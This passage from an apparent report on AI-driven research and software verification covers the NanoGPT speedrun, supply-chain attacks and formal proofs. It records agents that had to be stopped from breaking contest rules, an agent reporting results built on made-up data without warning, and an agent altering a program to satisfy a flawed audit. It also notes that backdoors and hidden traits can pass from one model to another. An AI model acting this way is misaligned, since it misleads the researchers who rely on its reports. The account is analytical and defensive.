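The most detailed public record of findings that do add up comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first appeared. Its founder, Jordan (2024), sets out the rules in a public code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contributors compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 processors, in as little time as possible. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At 3.28, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The target comes from a 2024 program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of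 GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. That program took 45 minutes to train the 124-million-weight model.

Contributors may change almost anything except the streams of training and test text. They build on the code of the previous record, so every new record tests a change together with the changes accepted before it. This makes the contest a better test of whether gains add up than a collection of separate papers, each with its own baseline.

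Because training involves chance, contributors must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than the 3.28 target. If ten trained models had losses with a standard deviation of 0.002, their average would have to be about 3.2782 or lower under a standard one-sided test.

If contributors tried 1,000 variants whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, about ten would pass this test by chance. The test also considers only the finished model's loss, so it doesn't show which parts of a submission made it faster. A related contest, whose rules appear in *record submissions*, instead requires each entry to beat the previous best loss by a set margin, at the same significance level.

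Jordan's list covers the records up to early 2025, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) continues it to late October 2026. The table shows a selection of these records.

| Date | Training time | Speed relative to the start | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× | Karpathy's GPT-2 program |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 9× | A faster library for attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to one another |
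| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 15× | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× | Dozens of small changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68× | Six or more changes in one submission |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× | Looking up repeated text |

Starting in January 2025, more than 70 records, most of them small improvements, cut the time by a factor of 3.2 to 67.6 seconds. About half of them cut it by 1% or less. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the 2025 improvements had appeared only in the contest's own code.

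METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, classified the first 77 records with help from an AI agent. Of the 31-fold speedup to March 2026, changes taken directly from existing papers or libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7. Existing ideas that contributors modified substantially contributed a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding, so reusing earlier findings accounted for roughly a factor of 20. New inventions became more common once contributors had caught up with the published research. One of the first 20 records used a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

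It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. In October 2024, when the small model trained three to four times as fast as its baseline, Jordan applied the same methods to a model with 1.5 billion weights. This larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of commonsense reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Jordan expects that some of the methods won't scale. Muon did spread to much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 from Chinese laboratories. Their adoption of Muon shows that it works at that size, but not how much it saves.

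*measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares the speedrun with Gundlach's experiments. Together with the earlier reproductions of GPT-2, the speedrun implies that the computation needed for a model of this kind fell by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026. Gundlach's results imply 1.58 a year at a similar scale from 2012 to 2023. The two sources differ more over the years that both cover, 2019 to 2023, for which the speedrun rate gives a total factor of 6.77 and the experiments give 2.85. Speedrun contributors may have fitted their changes too closely to this one contest, or the experiments may have left out some real innovations.

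The latest records are the hardest to interpret. The submission that reached 39.9 seconds changed the optimizer, the number of layers, the arithmetic precision and several other things at once. It cut the time by 41%, but without ablations nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

Brunborg then used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, about 50 times as much as the record-setting model of early 2025 trained on. The table lists which tokens follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Some passages, such as excerpts from the Bible and *Moby-Dick*, each appear only one to five times in the text used to build the table. On these passages, a model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, and the hints reduce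 this to between 0.03 and 0.19. This means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 1–3% to 83–97%. Most of the overall gain, though, comes from ordinary phrases that recur across the web.

This does improve text prediction, and it cut the time by a larger factor than all the other records since January 2025 combined. But a large model that trains directly on those 37 billion tokens would already have learned many of the repeated phrases, so the hints might save it much less time. The speedrun tests only one size of model, so the jump from 68 to 403 times doesn't show that training in general improved sixfold.

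### Agents as contributors

In mid-2025, AI agents struggled to recreate known speedrun records even with detailed hints. By April 2026, the official history credited four records jointly to an agent and a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, although they resembled recent human contributions. An agent called Station also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which human contributors had missed for months. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

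Successful examples give a flattering picture because failed attempts rarely become public. A later post, METR (2026), makes this point about AI contributions to problems of this kind. METR also ran its own test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, in which six models worked independently from the code of a March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that human contributors spent around 16 hours, worth about $2,500, on each 1% speedup, mostly on ideas that failed. That estimate is very rough because it rests on two interviews and an AI model's guesses.

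A separate track of the speedrun fixes the model and data, lets contributors change only the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, working on this track for about two weeks. They made roughly 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 processor-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record it was trying to beat. That 60-step lead is smaller than the 75 steps a person had saved by retuning Muon.

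The agents were good at combining other people's ideas. Claude Code's best result relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to ask what an agent was doing but sometimes to stop it from breaking the rules or to restart it.

The agents were weaker at testing the ideas they combined. They didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, so they may have rejected good ideas too early. They also kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. Only about 5% of the runs were ablations, including some that Prime Intellect used to simplify the results. One thorough round of ablations and retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude Code's lead over the human record, by removing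 harmful components.

Stronger models have since improved more from a similar starting point. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models, each lasting up to eight days on eight processors. In the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best run was by Claude Fable 5, which reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record was by then 2,600, so the model had closed 82% of the gap. It had closed only 41% after one day, which suggests that a short test would have underestimated it.

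Small differences in this ranking mean little. For example, Kimi K3 finished at 2,930 steps in one harness and 2,974 in another. *Prime Agent* (2026) verified each record by averaging over eight random seeds, and found that the choice of harness affected the final result little compared with the noise between runs.

Karpathy's autoresearch project applies the same approach to a newer GPT-2 program. An agent edits one file, trains the model, records the result and tries again. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that an agent found further improvements in one night to a program Karpathy had tuned by hand for months. Some of them interacted, so the best value of one setting depended on another. A person adjusting one setting at a time can easily miss such pairs, but an agent can try many of them. Karpathy expects less from agents where results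 are harder to measure.

### What AI does to the cost of replication

Agents have made the first step, reproducing a published result, much easier. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives an AI model the code and data behind a paper, and the model has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded on about 20% of tasks in 2024 and on nearly all of them 15 months later. Passing shows that a model can repeat an experiment, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the baseline was well tuned or whether the finding holds in a larger model.

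Agents can also start to improve on what they reproduce. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Claude Code papers from eleven fields, including image segmentation, molecular simulation and network security. The agent had to reproduce one published result in each and then beat it, normally within 20 attempts. It reportedly succeeded in all eleven cases, each within a working day. One program ran 193 times as fast as the original.

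Suwannik accepted these reports without running the code independently, and the details give reasons for caution. In the pattern-mining case, the published code found a different number of patterns than the paper reported, so it may not have been the version the paper described. The older method in the same paper also beat the new one on the chosen data, so the agent had to compare its results with the older method's. In the network security case, the original simulator was proprietary, so the agent built a substitute and tested it on 50 networks, while the paper had used 200. In other cases, the agent picked the wrong data file or used made-up data and reported plausible results without warning.

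A person had to notice these problems, and someone also has to check whether each improvement is new. A researcher using an agent to write one paper a day could produce more claimed improvements in a month than most reviewers could examine properly.

Suwannik also chose experiments that needed little computation, looking in most fields for papers whose code could process at least two datasets within 30 seconds. An agent saves the researcher's time, but it doesn't reduce the computation that a large training run needs. Testing a finding at full scale can therefore remain expensive even when the rest of the procedure costs almost nothing.

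Anthropic ran into the problem of scale in a project that it published in April 2026. Agents based on Claude worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measures how much of a performance gap the method recovers:

gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4%, and recovering 23% would mean 64.6%.

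Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents proposed and ran all the experiments.

The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is the test that matters most to a developer, so it was promising but not yet ready to build on. The gap of 23% to 97% is good evidence that agents can search quickly when the score is fixed. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly they can produce findings that hold elsewhere, because showing that a finding holds requires a larger and more expensive experiment.

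### Proofs that others can build on at once

A training method that works in one model may fail in another of a different size, but a theorem holds wherever its assumptions do. Once a computer has checked the proof, other mathematicians can use the theorem straight away.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that in three dimensions, under a smooth outside force, a solution can break down in finite time. Sunehag recounts that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI also released a version in Lean. The next day, a paper appeared whose writers had used a language model to inspect the Lean version, then applied the theorem to prove a further result.

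If a project depends on ten experimental findings, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding in the new setting, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. The team must either test them again or accept the risk. If the project depended instead on ten theorems that a computer had checked, the remaining doubts would be whether the checker is correct and whether the statements mean what people think they mean.

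Learning from the Navier–Stokes proof takes further work, as it does with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that people try to solve such problems mainly to develop mathematical understanding. He thought a solution from an autonomous system whose process stays hidden would add almost nothing to the field. Another early study of the Navier–Stokes proof was meant to supply some of that understanding, with a more accessible account of part of the construction and a clearer model of its core.

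## Verifying inherited code

Unlike machine-checked theorems, most inherited code comes without a proof that it is correct. A team taking over a library can check it in ways that take anywhere from a fraction of a second of computing to years of expert work. These checks find different faults, so the stronger ones don't replace the quicker ones. For example, a proof that a library never crashes doesn't protect a team that has downloaded a tampered copy.

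### Where the code came from

The easiest check confirms that a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm almost instantly that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A provenance record also identifies the source code the package came from and the service that built it.

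These checks catch a file that someone altered in transit or uploaded from the wrong place. They miss faults that were already there when the publisher signed the file, and they do not detect a thief who signs with the publisher's key. Singla and Davis also point out that a package's name and its maintainer's reputation often have little connection with the code that runs.

Attackers exploit that gap on a large scale. The security company Sonatype has counted more than 1.23 million malicious open-source packages, including over 454,000 that it first identified in 2025. Attacks on packages that people already trust can do more damage. In September 2025, an attacker used a fake website to steal the login of the maintainer of chalk, which colors text in a terminal. The attacker then added code that redirected cryptocurrency payments to chalk and 17 other packages, and published the altered versions.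 Together, the 18 packages had more than two billion downloads a week. A week later, a program called Shai-Hulud began stealing publishing credentials from developers' computers and using them to infect those developers' packages. It infected more than 500. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a library for making web requests, and published two versions that installed remote-control software.

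Provenance could have exposed the axios attack. The malicious release lacked the provenance record that an automated build had produced for the project's other recent releases. Installation tools accepted it anyway, because they don't require such a record by default. The altered versions of chalk and axios were available for only a few hours. A team that waits several days before installing updates would have avoided both, but waiting also delays security fixes.

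Signatures did not stop an attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, because the attacker was its legitimate publisher. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a maintainer. In early 2024 this person released validly signed versions containing a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under a chosen trigger. Here the trigger was a login attempt carrying the attacker's key. An engineer discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

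### What passing a test proves

A test is sound if only programs that meet the real goal can pass it, and complete if every program that meets the goal passes. Suppose the goal is to sort lists of numbers and the test consists of 50 lists. A program that stores the 50 correct answers and returns an empty list for anything else will pass, so the test is not sound. If the test also requires an answer within a millisecond, although speed is not part of the goal, a slow but correct program will fail, so the test is not complete either. An incomplete test wastes work by rejecting good components, while an unsound test accepts bad components that then become part of everything built on them.

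Testing every possible input would defeat the memorizing program. This is practical for a function with a single 16-bit input, which has 65,536 possible values. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

The usual compromise is to choose inputs at random after the program is finished. The memorizing program would fail almost immediately, but rarer faults take longer to find. If a program gives wrong answers on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability

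(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fault affects a fraction *p* of inputs, a tester needs about 3/*p* random tests for a 95% chance of catching it. That is 300 tests if one input in a hundred goes wrong, and 3 million if one in a million does. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes how to use the program's structure so that the work grows with the logarithm of the fault's rarity. Each tenfold increase in rarity would then add a fixed amount of testing instead of multiplying it by ten. Random testing won't find a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, because triggering it requires the attacker's key, which no tester will guess.

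Property-based testing checks whether code follows a general rule, such as that sorting an already sorted list leaves it unchanged, so testers don't need to know the right answer for each input. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that works out such rules from the code and tests whether they hold. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most heavily used scientific packages in Python.

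Running tests takes little besides computing time, but the tests can be faulty. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source projects. The audit led to 53 proposed repairs, and the repaired tests exposed two bugs in the tested software.

### Comparing a rewrite with the original

When a component replaces an older program, differential testing compares their outputs and treats the old program's output as correct. It can also catch departures from unwritten conventions. OpenAI lists such conventions among the things that translating source code alone cannot reproduce.

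*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a 2026 field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues from OpenAI and academic partners, describes eight projects in which research groups used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite scientific software. In one project, agents rewrote STAR, a program that finds where in a genome each short piece of sequenced RNA, called a read, came from. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of code and no active maintainer. On 10,000 yeast reads, the old and new programs agreed on the position and four other fields for 99.815% of single reads and 99.883% of paired ones. To get agreement above 90%, people had to trace individual reads through both programs.

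Whether 99.8% is enough depends on where the differences fall. Another project in the field report used a dataset of 186 million reads. At the same rate of disagreement, the two programs would differ on about 340,000 of them. If these were spread evenly, they would hardly affect a measurement of how active each gene is, but if they were concentrated in a few genes, they could change the conclusions about those genes. Yeast is also an easy case because few of its genes have introns, stretches that the cell cuts out of the RNA, while most human genes have several. Reads that span a cut are among the hardest to place, so the yeast result is weak evidence about human data.

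Tests on real data repeatedly revealed problems that small or artificial datasets had missed. In RustQC, a project that combined 15 quality-control programs into one, many of the unusual cases surfaced only on full-sized public datasets. The combined program cut the running time on 186 million reads from 15 hours 34 minutes to just under 15 minutes while producing equivalent numbers. In another project, changes to a genome-assembly program made it 25.1% faster on artificial data but only 14.7% faster on human reads.

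Comparing a copy with the original cannot show that the original was right, because a faithful copy reproduces its bugs. It also cannot check new functions, which have no original to compare against. Agents successfully reproduced parts of bayesm, a statistics package, and then added two methods that gave plausible results but contained errors, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. In one method, the agent had inverted a control parameter, so the program used 1/*x* instead of *x*. The other method had a wrongly scaled correction factor.

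Another bug in the first method appeared only when the researchers tested it on data with known answers. They generated thousands of artificial datasets, each from a true value chosen at random. For each dataset, the program drew a set of likely values, and the researchers recorded where the true value ranked among them. In a correct program, every rank is equally likely. The ranks were skewed to one side at first, and became roughly even after the researchers fixed the bug.

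The agents could also be wrong about which part was faulty. In a project that inserts known mutations into sequencing data, an audit raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agent responded by changing the program rather than the audit. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, never let the models judge the accuracy of their own work and built a separate set of tests instead. In seven of the eight projects, people decided what counted as success, and designing and running the checks took up much of their effort. The exception was a set of speed improvements whose output had to match the original byte for byte. The agent could build those checks itself because checking for an exact match requires no interpretation.

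The groups reported their own results on projects they had already completed, so Li and colleagues cannot say how often such rewrites fail. But the errors people caught are good evidence that plausible output and an agent's own approval are not enough to show that a rewrite is correct.

### Review by people and by models

A reviewer with an idea of what the code should do can check it without a reference program. Models have made this kind of check much less work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) covers an experiment on 21 known logic bugs, which break a rule the software should follow without necessarily crashing it. The bugs came from the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. Claude Mythos 5 received the old source code and had to produce an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently.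 In half the trials, it also received the rule that the bug broke.

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with symbols in place of numbers | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

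The reviewing agent found nearly twice as much when it knew the rule. A project is therefore easier for any reviewer to verify later if it records what its functions must guarantee. Fuzzing did badly because it mostly looks for crashes, and a program with a logic bug can return a wrong answer without crashing.

Newer models found many more of the bugs when reviewing the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains part of this, because the later models could describe most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs unfamiliar to every model, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five (56%). Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the other bugs. The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms a person would have to sort through, because the models could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run without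 penalty.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. The company tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. The test didn't measure how much time engineers would have spent on false alarms.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

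A second reviewer is valuable only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same defects, both miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, statisticians use a correlation *r*, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer misses a share *m*, the share that both miss is

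*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 12%. Out of 1,000 defects, 120 would get through instead of the 40 that a team assuming independence would expect.

The same problem arises when a model reviews code it wrote, because it may misread a requirement the same way both times. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own programs. The past incidents included mistakes by human engineers, so the one-third figure may overstate how much a Claude reviewer catches in code that Claude wrote.

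Programmers working separately can also make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone.

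Language models' errors also overlap considerably. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured whether two models overlook the same bug in a program, so their figures can't simply go into the formula as *r*.

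A team can estimate the overlap for its own reviewers by planting bugs. If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted bugs, including 12 that both miss, *r* is about 0.5. The estimate depends on how closely the planted bugs resemble real ones, which may be harder to find.

Reviews can also vary the model or the task. Li and colleagues describe an immunology program's migration in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns as author and reviewer. Changing the task may help even when the model stays the same. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in ordinary review. A model that has to state exactly what a function guarantees can't skip awkward cases as easily as one that only reads the code.

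### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models, has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By November 2, 2026, the project's count was 37,966 flaws, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349. Of those listed, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, leaving 5,276 valid entries. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, another 4,866 had been reported to them without a recorded fix, and Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193.

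The 217 fixes amount to about 0.6% of everything found, but maintainers had not heard about most of the flaws. A fairer measure is that they had fixed about 4% of the valid flaws reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, and the ledger may not record every fix. Even so, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 between September and November, while Anthropic added 4,613 entries.

Maintainers also have to work out which reports are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low in severity. But in Anthropic's earlier figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 candidates they reviewed by May, or 91%.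 Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the accuracy of the remaining 21,119 candidates is unknown.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable. Of 27 flaws that received official identifiers, it had rated eight as critical, and independent scoring confirmed one of those ratings. A flaw in Temporal, a system for running business processes, went from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A reviewer who sees only source code can easily miss such conditions, which depend on how people install and run the software.

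Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that serious flaws take an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A team that depends on a scanned library can't assume the latest version is safe, because the fix may not exist yet. The team could write its own fix, but would then have to maintain a local copy of the library.

### Clean source code and compromised programs

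Reproducible builds let outsiders check that the compiled program computers run came from the source code reviewers read. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Outsiders can then compile the source themselves and compare the result with the published program. The project first has to remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. After that, each check takes one compilation.

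This check shows when a build server has added something to the software, or when a release was made from something other than the public source. It could have revealed part of the XZ Utils attack, because the release archives contained a build script that was missing from the public code. It cannot detect a flaw in the source, because every uncompromised rebuild will contain the same flaw.

A corrupted compiler can get past a review of source code. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler in two ways. When the compiler recognizes the source code of the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. When it recognizes its own source code, it adds both alterations to the compiler it produces.

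The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and removes the changes from the source. Anyone who then recompiles the compiler from its clean source gets another corrupted compiler, and anyone who compiles the clean login program gets one that accepts the secret password. A reviewer could read every line of both programs and find nothing wrong. Comparing builds won't reveal the attack either if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because the builds will match.

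David Wheeler's reply, published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, is to check the suspect compiler, A, using its source code, S, and an independent compiler, T. The tester first confirms that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles S. The tester then compiles S with T to produce a new compiler, B. B should behave as S specifies, although its machine instructions will differ from A's because T translates code differently. Finally, the tester compiles S with B and compares the resulting file with A. If A is an accurate translation of S, then A and B do the same job and should produce the same file from S, so the result should match A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, the two files will differ.

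The method needs only a few compilations, but T must be able to compile S, and the compilation must give the same result each time. T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as no backdoor recognizes S and inserts the same alterations. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, so the protection depends on the compilers being independent. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to review S.

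Compilers also contain accidental bugs. The Anthropic study of logic bugs, for example, found a previously unknown one in the Rust compiler. One way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove properties of the program it produces. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete compiled Linux program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. The proof holds regardless of which compiler produced the program.

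The proof checker also needs to be verified, because it is a compiled program. Wheeler's idea applies here, since two independently written checkers are unlikely to accept the same invalid proof. Anthropic, for example, checked its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with a second implementation of Lean's core.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, formal verification was practical for only a few important programs. The figures for CompCert and seL4 in the table come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs for 123 libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) traces these libraries to Google's OSS-Fuzz project.

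| Project | Who wrote the proof | Lines of proof | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People, in about 3 person-years | 42,000 | Compiled programs behave as their source code requires |
| seL4 | People, in about 20 person-years | 200,000 | The kernel does what its specification requires |
| 123 libraries | Claude | About 180 million | Programs that test the libraries don't crash, under stated conditions |

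Claude wrote about 900 times as many lines of proof as the seL4 team, but for weaker specifications. The seL4 specification defines what the kernel must do in response to each request, while the libraries' specifications came from fuzz tests and require only that the code not crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. The proofs rule out memory errors on any input up to a set size.

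An image library could meet such a specification and still turn every picture upside down. The proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, functions that the original fuzz test never called, or inputs above the size limit, and some faults, like the one in the image decoder, appear only with very large inputs. They assume a RISC-V processor and a model of Linux, while most users run these libraries on other processors and the real Linux.

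РБК-Украина reports that the project also found a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and let the program write outside its memory, and a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude repaired the bugs it found and then proved the repaired versions. Attackers often use memory errors to take control of a program, so proving their absence is useful even when the proof doesn't show that the output is correct.

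Faults can also occur in the software that a verified program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside every Lean program. The proof had assumed that this code worked. The seL4 proof originally made similar assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

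As Succinct found, most of the remaining human work is in deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite a software kit in formal terms, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that this is an excellent way to find bugs but argue that it does not show the code is correct, because the model chose both the simplified description of the program and the properties to prove. If it misunderstood the program, it could prove something true of its description but not of the program. Their argument holds even though they work for a firm that sells verification.

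The original program can serve as the specification for a rewrite. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies this to translating a textbook's definitions and theorems from one proof language, Rocq, to another, Lean. For each of 1,276 statements, software generated a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, and models translated 97% of the statements with the required proofs. Such a proof compares the rewrite with the original on all inputs, instead of on 10,000 yeast reads, but any errors in the original carry over.

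Most software has no such reference. As Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes, its designers also can't foresee everything that users will do.

### Keeping a proof when the program changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. If every update required an entirely new proof, re-verifying a component could take more work than reusing it saves. Programmers can avoid much of this work by giving each function its own specification and proof. The proof for a function that calls another then relies only on the specification of the function it calls. Suppose 30 functions call one that sorts a list. If a programmer replaces the sorting function with a faster version, only the new version needs a proof, because it still meets the specification that the callers' proofs rely on. But if the new version also removes repeated entries, its specification has changed, and the proofs for all 30 callers must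 be rechecked.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, measured how much time reusing proofs saves when checking software that multiplies matrices, the main calculation in neural networks. Their method refines a design in steps, proves separately that each step preserves what the previous one computed, and reuses any proof whose premises have not changed. Reuse made checking 2.51 times as fast on a chain of five steps, but only 1.25 times as fast on real edits by an agent, which evidently changed more of the premises.

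A single proof can also cover a whole family of designs. In one example from Ding and Shang, a program copies blocks of numbers into *S* slots of fast memory and loads *P* blocks ahead of the one it is using. If it loads too far ahead, it overwrites a block that is still in use. The design is safe when

*P* ≤ *S* − 2 + *b*

where *b* is 1 if the program pauses after each block until all its threads have finished, and 0 if it does not. With three slots, the program can load one block ahead without the pause and two with it. An agent can then try many values of *S* and *P*, and each new design needs only this inequality checked instead of another proof. Ding and Shang confirmed the rule for 24 combinations in a small model of the processor, so it also depends on how well that model matches a real chip.

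Proofs about compiled programs may be harder to reuse. A new version of the compiler can rearrange instructions throughout a program even when the source code has not changed, so the old proof no longer applies. A model could write a new proof, as Claude did for the libraries it repaired. If the specification stays the same, nobody needs to read the new proof once the checker accepts it, but people have to review the specification again if the update changes what the program is supposed to do.

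## Verifying inherited models

A team that inherits a trained model can't read the weights the way it reads inherited code, because hardly any single weight has a meaning that can be compared with a requirement. The team has to rely on the model's history, its behavior and statistical traces in its weights.

### How one model inherits from another

Fine-tuning starts from a full copy of the parent model's weights, so the child model begins with all of the parent's abilities, errors and biases, and any backdoor it contains. Further training then changes some of these. Many developers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them.

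Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base, without further training. A common method adds up what each model changed:

merged weight = base + *a* × (model 1 − base) + *b* × (model 2 − base)

If a weight is 0.20 in the base model, 0.26 in one parent model and 0.18 in the other, and *a* and *b* are both one half, the merged weight is 0.22. The merged model can inherit abilities and faults from both parents, though averaging may weaken them.

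In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers without inheriting its weights. The student also learns any mistakes in those answers that the team fails to filter out. A model can also act as a judge that scores a student's answers during training, in which case the student receives only the scores.

| Route | What the new model receives | What can come with it | Can its weights reveal the parent? |
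|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the parent's weights | Abilities, errors, biases, backdoors, license terms | Usually |
| Merging | A mixture of several models' weights | Some of each parent's abilities and faults, and all their license terms | Often, including the proportions |
| Distillation | Text the teacher wrote | Abilities, errors, hidden traits, limits in the teacher's terms of use | No |
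| Scoring by a judge | Scores for its own answers | The judge's preferences, including hidden ones | No |

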